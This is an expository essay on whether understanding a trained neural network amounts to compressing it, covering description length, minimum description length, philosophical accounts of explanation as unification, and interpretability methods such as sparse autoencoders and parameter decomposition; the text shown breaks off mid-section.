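# Explaining a trained neural network by compressing what it has learned

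## What a trained network is and how the length of a description is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that no person chose. Engineers fix the layout of the calculation, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the program does well on a set of examples. Networks made this way recognise images, play games and write text. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Some researchers in the field and some philosophers of science propose that understanding a network means finding a much shorter description that reproduces most of what it does. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a trained network is and how to measure the length of a description of it.

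### Weights, activations and the learned function

A network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with eight inputs, each either 0 or 1, computes a majority vote if every weight is 1 and the bias is −4, because its output is positive exactly when five or more of the inputs are 1.

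Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

*Training* is the procedure that sets a network's weights. It usually starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on some examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The trained network computes a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, called its *learned function*. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe the possible settings of a design with p weights as a p-dimensional space, where each point is one network that computes one function. Several points can share a function. For example,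 swapping units within a layer changes the list of weights but none of the outputs (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*).

### Full access without understanding

Anyone who has a trained network can see every weight and elementary operation in it, and can compute any activation on any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this fact in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They write that nobody can say how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, or how it picks one move over another in the board game Go, except by pointing at the weights and operations.

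They contrast this with the code that produces such a network. Fewer than 100 lines define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students in a deep learning course come to understand those lines well. The result of running them is millions of weights. (The recipe is therefore very short and does yield the network, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who equates short descriptions with understanding.)

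Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to the world from which the weights get their content. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a compact way to state how good a Go position is, and any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information. Knowledge of ordinary objects is also hard to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle yields such facts. At the time of writing, networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording would like an "intermediate language" between the weights and plain words. Their test is whether people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without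 training one. They leave open whether such a language exists.

Seven years later the gap remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". There is now a partial exception, which bears directly on the 2019 test. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, with no training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reproduced this result for the arcade game Breakout, using a network with 20,486 weights. They then had two models translate the network back into Python from its weights and the rules of the game, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

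Astra had made that network by turning a plan into weights, and only about 4% of the weights were non-zero. Trained networks are harder to explain. Astra recovered the nine holes and their positions from the weights of a network trained on the game Whac-A-Mole, but missed which action whacks a mole. It also could not write a good network for a task that has no neat underlying program. Its classifiers for handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design and 82% for a simple comparison with the average image of each digit. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found a similar divide on a much larger set of tasks. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer follows from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on learned weights, mostly where the answer also depended on real data that Astra could not see.

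Full access to a trained network does not by itself give us an understanding of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a reversal of natural science, since the observations are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) concludes that the full sequence of matrices in a network is an explicit description of it but in general not an informative one, because an algorithm should be a succinct description of the programs that implement it. Information theory provides a unit for measuring how succinct a description is.

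### Bits, codes and the shortest program

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in a given code. A code assigns each possible object its own string of 0s and 1s, so that a receiver who knows the code can recover the object from the string. If there are M equally probable objects, each string needs log₂ M bits. If some objects are more probable than others, a good code gives them shorter strings, and the ideal length for an object of probability P is −log₂ P bits. An object with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10.

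Grünwald stresses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that this correspondence runs in both directions, so every probability distribution yields a code and every code implies a distribution. Short strings are therefore scarce, and a code can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all binary sequences of a given length by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. This limit holds only if the code is fixed in advance, since anyone who has already seen the object can invent a code that writes it as a single "1".

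A programming language can also serve as a code. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, and that of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The other records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

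No computer program can find the shortest program for every object, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can tell which. But any program that works sets an upper bound on the complexity. If a 100-bit program computes a function, the function's complexity is at most 100 bits, though failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a computable version that considers only programs that finish within a set amount of time and memory. As these limits rise, its value falls towards the true complexity.

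The *invariance theorem* limits how much this definition depends on the choice of language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the short proof. If we write a simulator of language A in language B, we can put it in front of any program in A to get a program in B that produces the same object. The shortest program in B is therefore longer than the shortest in A by at most about the length of the simulator, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for long objects, but for short ones it can be larger than the differences being compared.

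### Rules with corrections

Most real data follow a rule only roughly. A *two-part code* handles this by sending the rule first and then whatever the receiver needs to correct it. If H is the rule and D the data, the total length is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where the second term is the length of the data for a receiver who already has H. A rule that fits well leaves little to correct. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the rule with the smallest total. Grünwald illustrates it with curves through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state but misses the pattern, so the corrections are long. A curve with enough bends to pass through every point needs no corrections, but stating it is expensive. The smallest total lies somewhere between.

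In work on neural networks, the rule H is usually the network, and the data are the labels on its training examples. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows how inefficient it is to write out every weight in full. At the standard 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as a list of the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Shorter codes for the weights exist, but any two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the trade-off (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026).

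Explaining a network turns these roles around. The network's own outputs become the data, and the explanation becomes the rule.

### An example with 256 inputs

Suppose a network takes eight bits as input and returns one bit. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so a *lookup table*, a list of the output for each input in a fixed order, is 256 bits long. The table describes the network's outputs exactly but contains no rule for producing them.

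Now suppose somebody notices that the output is 1 when at least five of the input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, except on three inputs. In Python the rule is `sum(x)>4`, which is nine characters including the newline, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character. Since the output is a single bit, identifying an exceptional input is enough to correct it. There are C(256,3) = 2,763,520 ways to choose three inputs out of 256, so identifying the three exceptions takes log₂ 2,763,520, or about 21.4 bits. The receiver also needs the number of exceptions. Grünwald has a simple code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for a positive whole number k. To allow for zero exceptions, we encode the number of exceptions plus one, which is 4 here and takes 5 bits. The full description is about 98 bits long and recovers the function exactly.

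| Description | Rule (bits) | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) | Inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | none | 256 | 256 of 256 |
| "Always 0" with exceptions | 16 | 249 to 254 | 265 to 270 | 256 of 256 |
| Majority rule with exceptions | 72 | 26.4 | 98.4 | 256 of 256 |
| Majority rule alone | 72 | 0 | 72 | 253 of 256 |

The "always 0" row shows why MDL counts both the rule and its exceptions. That rule is far shorter than the majority rule, but it is wrong on at least 90 inputs, and the rule and its list of exceptions together are longer than the lookup table. With about 47 exceptions, the majority rule would also save nothing over the table. By the counting argument, a code fixed in advance can save more than 157 of the 256 bits for at most one in 2¹⁵⁷ of the functions from eight bits to one.

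Raw weights are a poor description even here. The single unit from the beginning computes the majority rule exactly with eight weights and one bias. At 32 bits per number, these take 288 bits, more than the lookup table, and the unit still gets the three exceptions wrong.

The description in the last row of the table leaves out the exceptions. This makes it 26.4 bits shorter but also lossy, because the three odd outputs can't be recovered from it. Most explanations of real networks are lossy too, so they need both a length and a measure of how much they lose.

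### Fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

That number is *fidelity*, the degree to which an explanation's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Comparing the two sets of outputs is a common test; *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that use it. Fidelity differs from being right about the world. Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a faithful copy of a network may reproduce its mistakes too.

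Fidelity depends heavily on the stated set of inputs. The bare majority rule has a fidelity of 98.8% on all 256 inputs, counted equally, but 0% on the three exceptions alone. Rao therefore separates the expected error, an average over the inputs that are likely to occur, from the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. Burger measured how misleading an average can be by fitting simple models around 50 chosen inputs of a small classifier, each meant to explain the classifier's behaviour near its own input. The mean squared disagreement in predicted probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods and about twice as large, 0.109, close to the chosen inputs.

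An explanation with perfect fidelity on every input may still not show how the network computes its outputs. The Python expression `sorted(x)[3]` puts the eight bits in order and reads off the fourth from the bottom, which is 1 exactly when at least five of them are 1. It agrees with `sum(x)>4` on all 256 inputs, although it sorts the bits instead of counting them. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which the steps in an explanation match the steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatory faithfulness. Under their criterion, which can in principle be checked, the intermediate values in the explanation should closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. If a network sorted the bits, the counting program would be a less faithful description of it than the sorting program, even though it is shorter.

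Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, ran a small experiment, which he presents as preliminary, showing how such a mismatch can arise by itself. The original network computed absolute values, using two ReLU units for each input number. He trained a transcoder, a substitute for a network layer that learns to predict the layer's output while keeping few of its own units active at a time. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit for that input alone, which the original network does not have. The extra unit let the transcoder handle a frequent input with fewer active units, so the pressure towards a simpler account produced the wrong mechanism. Olah worries that such a substitute can score well on familiar inputs and then behave differently from the network on unfamiliar ones.

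## The claim that to understand something is to compress it

Despite results like Olah's, a line of work in the philosophy of science treats economy as what makes an account explanatory. It began with laws of nature rather than neural networks, and it measured economy by counting first laws, then patterns of argument, and later bits.

### Counting laws and patterns of argument

Water turns to steam when heated because its molecules move faster and eventually escape the forces between them. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked why an explanation like this gives us understanding. Leading us to expect the steam isn't enough, since a falling barometer leads us to expect a storm without showing why storms occur. An explanation also doesn't have to be more familiar than what it explains. Physics often explains familiar things, like the reflection of light, in terms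 of unfamiliar ones, like electromagnetic waves.

Friedman looks instead at what else the theory explains. The kinetic theory of gases treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. If physicists could derive only the Boyle–Charles law from it, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, they would have replaced one brute fact with another. But they can also derive Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and the heat capacities of gases. The same laws of mechanics also explain the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies. On Friedman's view, science gives understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept". This improves our picture of nature as a whole, even if the basic facts that remain are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

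This view needs a way to count laws, because four laws joined by "and" make a single sentence. Friedman counts a sentence as one law only if it can't be divided into parts that are each acceptable independently of the whole. A part is independently acceptable if there can be sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not sufficient for accepting the whole. One law explains another if it implies the other and reduces the number of separate laws needed to state its own independently acceptable consequences. The joined sentence fails this test because it still counts as four laws. Friedman admits he has little to say about what independent acceptability is. Kitcher later produced counterexamples to the formal definition, and Gemes (1994) offered a repair in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*. Description length avoids the problem of counting laws, because four laws take about as many bits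 in one sentence as in four separate ones.

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counts patterns of argument instead. A pattern consists of an argument with blanks, rules for filling them, and a record of which lines follow from which. One line might be "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", meaning that organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P. The best system of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent about what may fill the blanks. Otherwise a single pattern, "any argument at all", would cover everything. A derivation counts as an explanation because it belongs to the best system.

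Kitcher does not say how to weigh conclusions, patterns and stringency against each other. He hopes that whenever two systems have different merits, a third will combine them, but he does not know whether this is true. Counting patterns also favors the pattern "p, therefore p", with a filling rule that lists every sentence we want to derive. This single, very strict pattern yields all the conclusions without explaining any of them. The filling rule is in effect a lookup table, and a count of patterns ignores its length. Kitcher's ban on artificial groupings, which he introduces for other reasons, might exclude this pattern. Counting bits would make the ban unnecessary here, because the list would add to the total.

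### Theories as short programs

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who co-founded the study of program length as a measure of information, used bits from the start. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". He treats a theory as a program that computes the observations, and the best theory as the shortest such program. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular.

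In an essay for the magazine Inference, Chaitin requires the program's output to match the data exactly, adding "No approximations!" By that standard, the majority rule from the earlier example is a theory of the network's outputs only when combined with its list of exceptions. But Chaitin doesn't limit how long the program can run, so the laws of physics can be short even if it takes an extremely long computation to get from them to everyday experience.

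Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) applies the same mathematics to the question of whether beliefs are real. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if there is a description of them shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found it. He illustrates this with a picture of black and white bars, printed several times with different amounts of random noise. When there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes fewer bits than recording every dot. With enough noise, that description is no shorter than the copy, and there is no longer a pattern. Two observers may also settle on different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complex with few, and both patterns can be real. This is the trade-off in a two-part code. Dennett's criterion determines when there is something in the data to understand, but not whether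 a person who has the short description understands the data.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), turned the idea into a definition of understanding. In outline, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. The full definition has several clauses:

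- It compares two people. Wilkenfeld takes plain statements that somebody understands something to rest on such comparisons.
- What they understand can be anything, including an event, a person, a painting or a proof.
- The comparison is relative to a context. A grasp of logic that is good enough to pass a course may not be good enough to chair a logic programme.
- The person has a "representation/process pair", which is a stored kernel and the ability to unpack it.
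- The pair generates more information "of a kind that is useful" in the context. The fonts in a logic textbook don't count when we are assessing a logic student. Once the context has fixed the right kind, producing more of it counts even if nobody needs it at that moment.
- This includes some information about which information is relevant, so a person who produces a flood of facts and can't pick out the important ones understands less.
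- The representation is accurate. Wilkenfeld would drop this clause if it turned out that false theories can give understanding. He also assumes that the representation doesn't generate too many falsehoods, since in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.
- The representation has a shorter description length, which Wilkenfeld measures with a two-part code.

The kernel and the process both have to be the person's own. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program does not understand much. Anyone can get all of a neural network's outputs by running it, but on his definition this does not count toward the person's understanding, because the computer does the work.

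His main example is the proof that a system of logical rules is sound, which means that the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. An experienced logician has not memorised this proof, and would probably word it differently each time she wrote it out. She remembers the rules of the system and that the proof works by induction, showing that if all derivations up to a certain length are safe, then so are those one step longer. She also knows how to carry out an induction, so she can rebuild the rest.

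One of Wilkenfeld's fellow graduate students instead memorised a whole soundness proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been stuck. The logician would also be stuck if she forgot the rules of the system. But she can work out much more of the proof from much less memorised material, and Wilkenfeld holds that her understanding consists in this ability.

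### Three claims in one slogan

"Comprehension is compression" can mean that understanding something requires compressing it, that compressing something is enough to understand it, or that more compression brings more understanding. Writers on the subject accept different combinations of these claims. For Friedman and Kitcher, "compression" means using fewer laws or fewer patterns.

| Author | Is compression necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Does its degree measure understanding? |
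|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Yes, for explaining laws | Yes, for explaining laws | Yes, other things being equal |
| Kitcher | Yes | Yes | It ranks systems of explanation, not people |
| Chaitin | Yes | The slogan implies it | Yes |
| Wilkenfeld | Not for minimal understanding | No | Yes, if people can use the compression |

### Whether understanding requires compression

Chaitin gives the argument for necessity in *The Limits of Reason* (2006), an article for *Scientific American*. Its steps are roughly these:

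1. Any data, even random data, have a theory as long as the data themselves, namely a program that contains the data and prints them.
2. A theory that we could have had whatever the data were tells us nothing about these data in particular.
3. So a theory as long as its data is worthless, and a useful theory has to be shorter.

The last step is weak because a program that prints the data is only one theory of that length, and another equally long theory might be informative. Suppose the data are a single shadow length of three digits, which takes about 10 bits. The law that relates shadows to heights takes longer to state, but it still helps us understand the shadow. Friedman's global view suggests answering this by comparing the length of the law with the length of the data on all the shadows it covers. This makes the claim much more plausible, but it no longer applies to one fact at a time.

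Wilkenfeld considers a more everyday counterexample, in which his six-year-old daughter understands why he is late home from work when he tells her that a meeting ran long. She may have no general ideas about meetings that would let her derive anything else, so what she knows doesn't seem to be compressed. Wilkenfeld accepts that she knows why he was late and may have some understanding of it. His definition only requires that a person who can generate more information from the same description understands better. His spouse understands better because she has been stuck in meetings herself and can work out what might have delayed this one and how he probably felt.

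Anyone who gives this reply gives up the claim that all understanding requires compression. It is also doubtful that the spouse compresses more. She infers more from the same sentence, but she uses years of stored knowledge about meetings to do it. If that knowledge counts as part of her representation, hers is much longer than her daughter's. Friedman avoids such cases because his theory covers only laws, and he thinks explanations of particular events are comparatively rare in the physical sciences. That restriction would be a problem for anyone studying a neural network, since people often want to know why it gave a particular output.

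### Whether compression is enough

A short description of something isn't sufficient for understanding it, because a description can use regularities that nobody grasps. For example, a compressed file of a network's weights uses regularities in the weights, but nobody understands the network by reading the file. The argument that a short enough description is sufficient starts from the fact that random data don't compress, so anyone who shortens a description must have used some regularity in the data. It then takes understanding something to mean grasping its regularities, and wrongly assumes that using a regularity means grasping it.

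Wilkenfeld agrees that not every compression improves understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a student could memorize a short rule for those symbols and learn the rest by rote. The student would have slightly less to remember but would understand the proof no better. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition concerns people, who would rarely store a proof that way, and that the kinds of compression people find useful generally improve their understanding.

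Wilkenfeld answers an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys in the same way. Logic can be built from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), instead of "and", "or", "not" and so on, but the result is harder to understand even though it is more unified. Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise such a system, so for them it compresses nothing. This reply makes the difference between helpful and unhelpful compression depend on facts about human minds, which a count of bits doesn't include.

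Preferring shorter descriptions does help exclude irrelevant detail. Suppose a magician puts a hex on some salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves, but the hex doesn't explain anything. Kitcher points out that an explanation by hexing covers only hexed salt, so we would either leave unhexed salt unexplained or need the ordinary chemical pattern as well. In a two-part code, the word "hexed" lengthens the rule without removing any corrections.

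The direction of explanation is a harder problem. Given the sun's elevation, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height. We can calculate the height from the shadow just as easily, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Kitcher credits Sylvain Bromberger with pressing this kind of objection in the 1960s against Carl Hempel's view that to explain a fact is to derive it from premises that include a law of nature.

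The objection also applies to compression. Suppose we measure the shadows of ten poles on flat ground at 100 different moments. We can calculate all 1,000 shadow lengths from the ten heights and the sun's 100 elevations, which are 110 numbers in total. But we can also calculate them from the ten shadow lengths at the first moment and the same 100 elevations, because those give us the heights. The two descriptions are about equally long and equally easy to use, but only the first starts from what causes the shadows. Similarly, if one activation in a neural network is always twice another activation in the layer before it, we can calculate either from the other, although only the earlier one produces the later one.

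The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a distinction from Jaegwon Kim that helps explain the difficulty. Some philosophers think explanatory relations are logical relations between our descriptions of things, while others think they are relations in the world, such as cause and effect. Length is a property of descriptions, so a theory of understanding as compression needs something other than length to determine the direction of explanation.

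Kitcher tries to use the breadth of explanatory patterns to show why a tower's shadow doesn't explain its height. We normally explain a thing's size by how it originated and how it has changed since. For a tower, this means the designer's plan and the fact that the tower has stayed much the same. The same pattern covers organisms, stars and mountain ranges. If we also explained heights by shadows, we would need an extra pattern and would gain no new conclusions. If we used shadows instead, we could not explain the size of an unlit object.

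An opponent could explain an unlit object's size by the shadow it *would* cast if somebody lit it. But the size of an embryo's gut would then have to be explained by the shadow its lining would cast if somebody unrolled it, and a DNA molecule would need a coating and a beam of radiation. Kitcher objects that this groups unrelated properties under one name, so the opponent is really using many patterns. He allows only *projectible* predicates, roughly those for which known cases support predictions about new ones.

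Kitcher recognises that this defence depends on the language. In a language with one short word for all those shadow properties, the opponent's pattern would look simple. (Description length has the same problem when the code is chosen after the fact.) Kitcher replies that we may not change the language when there are good arguments against the change. He also holds that our view of what causes what comes from the order of our explanations. So if a radically different system used shadows to explain heights and unified our beliefs just as well, he would conclude that we had been wrong to reject such explanations. That is hard to accept, because a pole blocks the light whatever system of explanations we adopt.

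Wilkenfeld instead denies that understanding always runs from cause to effect. In some contexts, understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly means grasping that it helped start the First World War. Wilkenfeld reports that he had forgotten who the archduke was, but could infer from the war that the archduke was important and that the assassins were foreigners. If someone asks "why" and means "what caused it?", only causal information will do, but Wilkenfeld attributes this restriction to the question and not to the nature of understanding.

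Wilkenfeld's point is fair, but it doesn't show that a short description explains how a network works. "How does the network compute this output?" is a causal question. By his own standard, an answer has to give the right causal information, and a short answer may not.

### Whether more compression means more understanding

The claim about degree is the one that would make description length a measure of understanding. In another essay by Chaitin, the extent of the compression measures the understanding. Wilkenfeld argues for a similar view as follows:

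1. Real understanding includes the ability to apply what one has to new cases.
2. A person who can generate wholly new proofs from a mathematical theory understands it better than one who can generate a single new consequence.
3. So the ratio of what people can generate to what they store matters, and this ratio is a matter of compression.

The example about proofs supports only half of this conclusion. It keeps the theory the same and varies how much people get out of it, so it does not show that a person who gets the same results from a smaller store understands better. The definition also leaves unclear who understands better when one person generates more information than another but from a longer representation. Wilkenfeld says his account might one day allow measurement, but he calls this advantage "speculative".

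Wilkenfeld also notes that his definition can favour a complicated curve even when a simpler one seems to be the real pattern. Suppose 22 data points lie near a quadratic curve, with some random error. Storing the quadratic and all 22 errors can take more space than storing a curve with ten powers of x that follows the points more closely. Wilkenfeld accepts this result if we want to understand only those 22 points. If we want to understand their place in the wider world, the quadratic is better, because it predicts new data more accurately. The degree of understanding therefore depends on which data we count. Similarly, the best compression of a network's outputs on one set of inputs may not be the best on a larger set.

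In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) argues that compression is only part of understanding. He proposes that a person who understands something has a mental representation structured as a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The points might stand for facts or events, and the lines for logical or causal connections. The person must also be able to work with the graph, for instance by producing other representations from it.

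He illustrates the compression with a graph of four points, a, b, c and d, and four lines: ab, ac, bc and cd. We could list the four lines, or we could say that every point is connected to every other, which gives six lines, and then remove ad and bd. The second description, a two-part code, has three entries instead of four, and the savings can be considerable on large graphs.

Morales Carbonell concludes, however, that a more compressed representation can serve a particular task worse. A full table of which points in a graph are connected takes up a lot of space, but it shows at once whether a line joins any two points. A list of each point's neighbours is much shorter but makes that check slower. He also suggests that, other things being equal, a person whose graph is more connected may understand more, and that in some cases this could matter more than compression. He says that whether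 human minds store graphs at all is an empirical question.

His paper also mentions a possible way to recover the direction of explanation. The hypothesis is that if X causes Y, describing X first and then Y given X compresses the data better than the opposite order. That may work for some data, but it doesn't help with the ten flagpoles, where both descriptions need 110 numbers.

Morales Carbonell also points out that most representations of the world leave something out, and that we generally can't measure how much because we have no complete description to compare them with. A trained network is unusual because researchers can check a shorter description against the network itself.

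## Short descriptions of a network's activations and parameters

Anyone checking a shorter description against a network must first specify which aspect of the network it describes. There are at least four possible aspects, and a short description of one may be little help with the others.

| What to shorten | What a short description looks like | What it can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A smaller file that restores the same numbers | What any of the numbers do |
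| The activations on each input | A few dictionary entries and their strengths | How each layer produces the next layer's activations |
| The input-output behaviour | A rule with few exceptions | Whether the network follows that rule |
| The computation | A few steps that match the network's own | Details too small to affect the output much |

A smaller weight file is the easiest of these to get and the least informative. Part of the file only records the order of the units in each layer, which doesn't affect the outputs. Recording the order of 3,072 units in a layer takes about 31,000 bits.

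A weight can also be described by when it matters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short description of the texts on which removing a given weight changes a network's predictions, then checked the description on new text. This worked for 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers (language models of the usual design, but with most weights equal to zero) and for a smaller share in ordinary transformers. Even a correct description of this kind does not explain what the weight contributes.

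A rule for the input-output behaviour can be short and still describe the wrong process, as with the programs that count and sort the same eight bits. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, want to describe the computation itself. Nobody has a good way to measure its length directly, so researchers have instead looked for short descriptions of two things that are easier to count: the activations on each input and the parameters (weights and biases) that the network needs for that input.

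### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a particular pattern of activation across many units.

Researchers look for these directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network in two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations into a longer list of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder contains a dictionary with one direction per entry. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Training rewards accuracy and penalises non-zero strengths. To find out what an entry stands for, people look at the texts on which it is active.

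Sparsity is a proxy for ease of understanding, which is hard to train for because measuring it takes human ratings. Optimizing for sparsity alone leads to a dictionary with a separate entry for every list of activations in the data. This dictionary never needs more than one active entry, but it is useless because it is just a lookup table.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description length instead. They imagine somebody who wants to send a network's activations to a friend and can tolerate a certain amount of error. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each input, the sender then states which entries are active and how strongly. This is a two-part code with the dictionary as the rule. If L₀ of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

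L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

Naming one entry in a dictionary of D entries takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active entries for the same accuracy, but each one takes more bits to name.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and assume 7 bits for each strength. The layer has 768 activations per token (a word or part of a word).

| What the sender transmits | Active entries | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
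|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The output of a sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 times the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry. The formula instead adds 7 bits to the 1,999, giving 2,006. With that total, the sparse autoencoder's code is still the shortest, but by much less. It is also the only lossy code of the three, capturing 93% of the variance in the activations.

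The comparison also depends on giving the lookup table an entry for every possible text. If the table covered only a particular collection of a billion tokens, naming an entry would take 30 bits, and the table would easily beat the autoencoder. Counting the dictionary rules this table out, because each entry takes 5,376 bits to write down and may be used for only one token. The formula omits the dictionary on the grounds that its size is fixed while the number of inputs grows. This is reasonable for the autoencoder, whose dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, an amount offset by the savings after roughly 39,000 tokens. But a lookup table's dictionary grows with the data, so omitting it leaves out most of the bits the table requires.

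### Neither the sparsest nor the densest

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders of different widths and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. To count bits, they rounded the strengths to about 5 bits each, which barely changed the error, and calculated the length of an efficient code from how often each value occurred.

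Narrow dictionaries needed many active entries per image, and the entries looked like small dots or smudges. Very wide ones needed few, but their entries resembled whole digits from the collection, and each took more bits to identify. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description. Its entries looked like pen strokes, which can be part of several different digits. Strokes seem the most natural way to break up a digit, but this is a judgement by eye about simple images, and it doesn't test whether the same criterion finds the best dictionary for a language model.

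Description length can also help with *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with several narrow ones. For example, one known dictionary has dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one entry for each and use both when both features are present. Or it could have three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so a criterion based only on sparsity selects it.

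The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together. If they are independent, both are present on 1% of inputs. Stating which entries are active then takes an average of 0.94 bits with two entries and 0.95 with three, so splitting is slightly worse. If both are present on 8% of inputs, the three entries take only 0.69 bits and splitting is clearly better. The criterion therefore allows a separate entry for a combination only if the combination is common enough for the entry to reduce the average number of bits.

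Description length also favours hierarchies that sparsity penalises. Every bird is an animal, so a sender can first say whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, say whether "bird" is too. This always takes fewer bits than separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", although every bird then activates two entries instead of one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*, meaning that an explanation of several active entries together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each. A low bit count doesn't guarantee this. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. Directions that add up meet the requirement, and so do hierarchies, because a person can understand each tree of related entries separately. A code that relied on arbitrary interactions between entries might be shorter, but a person would have to understand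 all the entries at once.

### From activations to parameters

Even a perfect description of a network's activations at every layer would not explain how the weights turn one layer's activations into the next. Transcoders don't reliably explain this either, because the substitute layer can learn a structure that the original doesn't have, as in Olah's experiment.

*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the basic reason for this: if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method in this line, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for a set of *components*,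 each a list of the same length, with three properties:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

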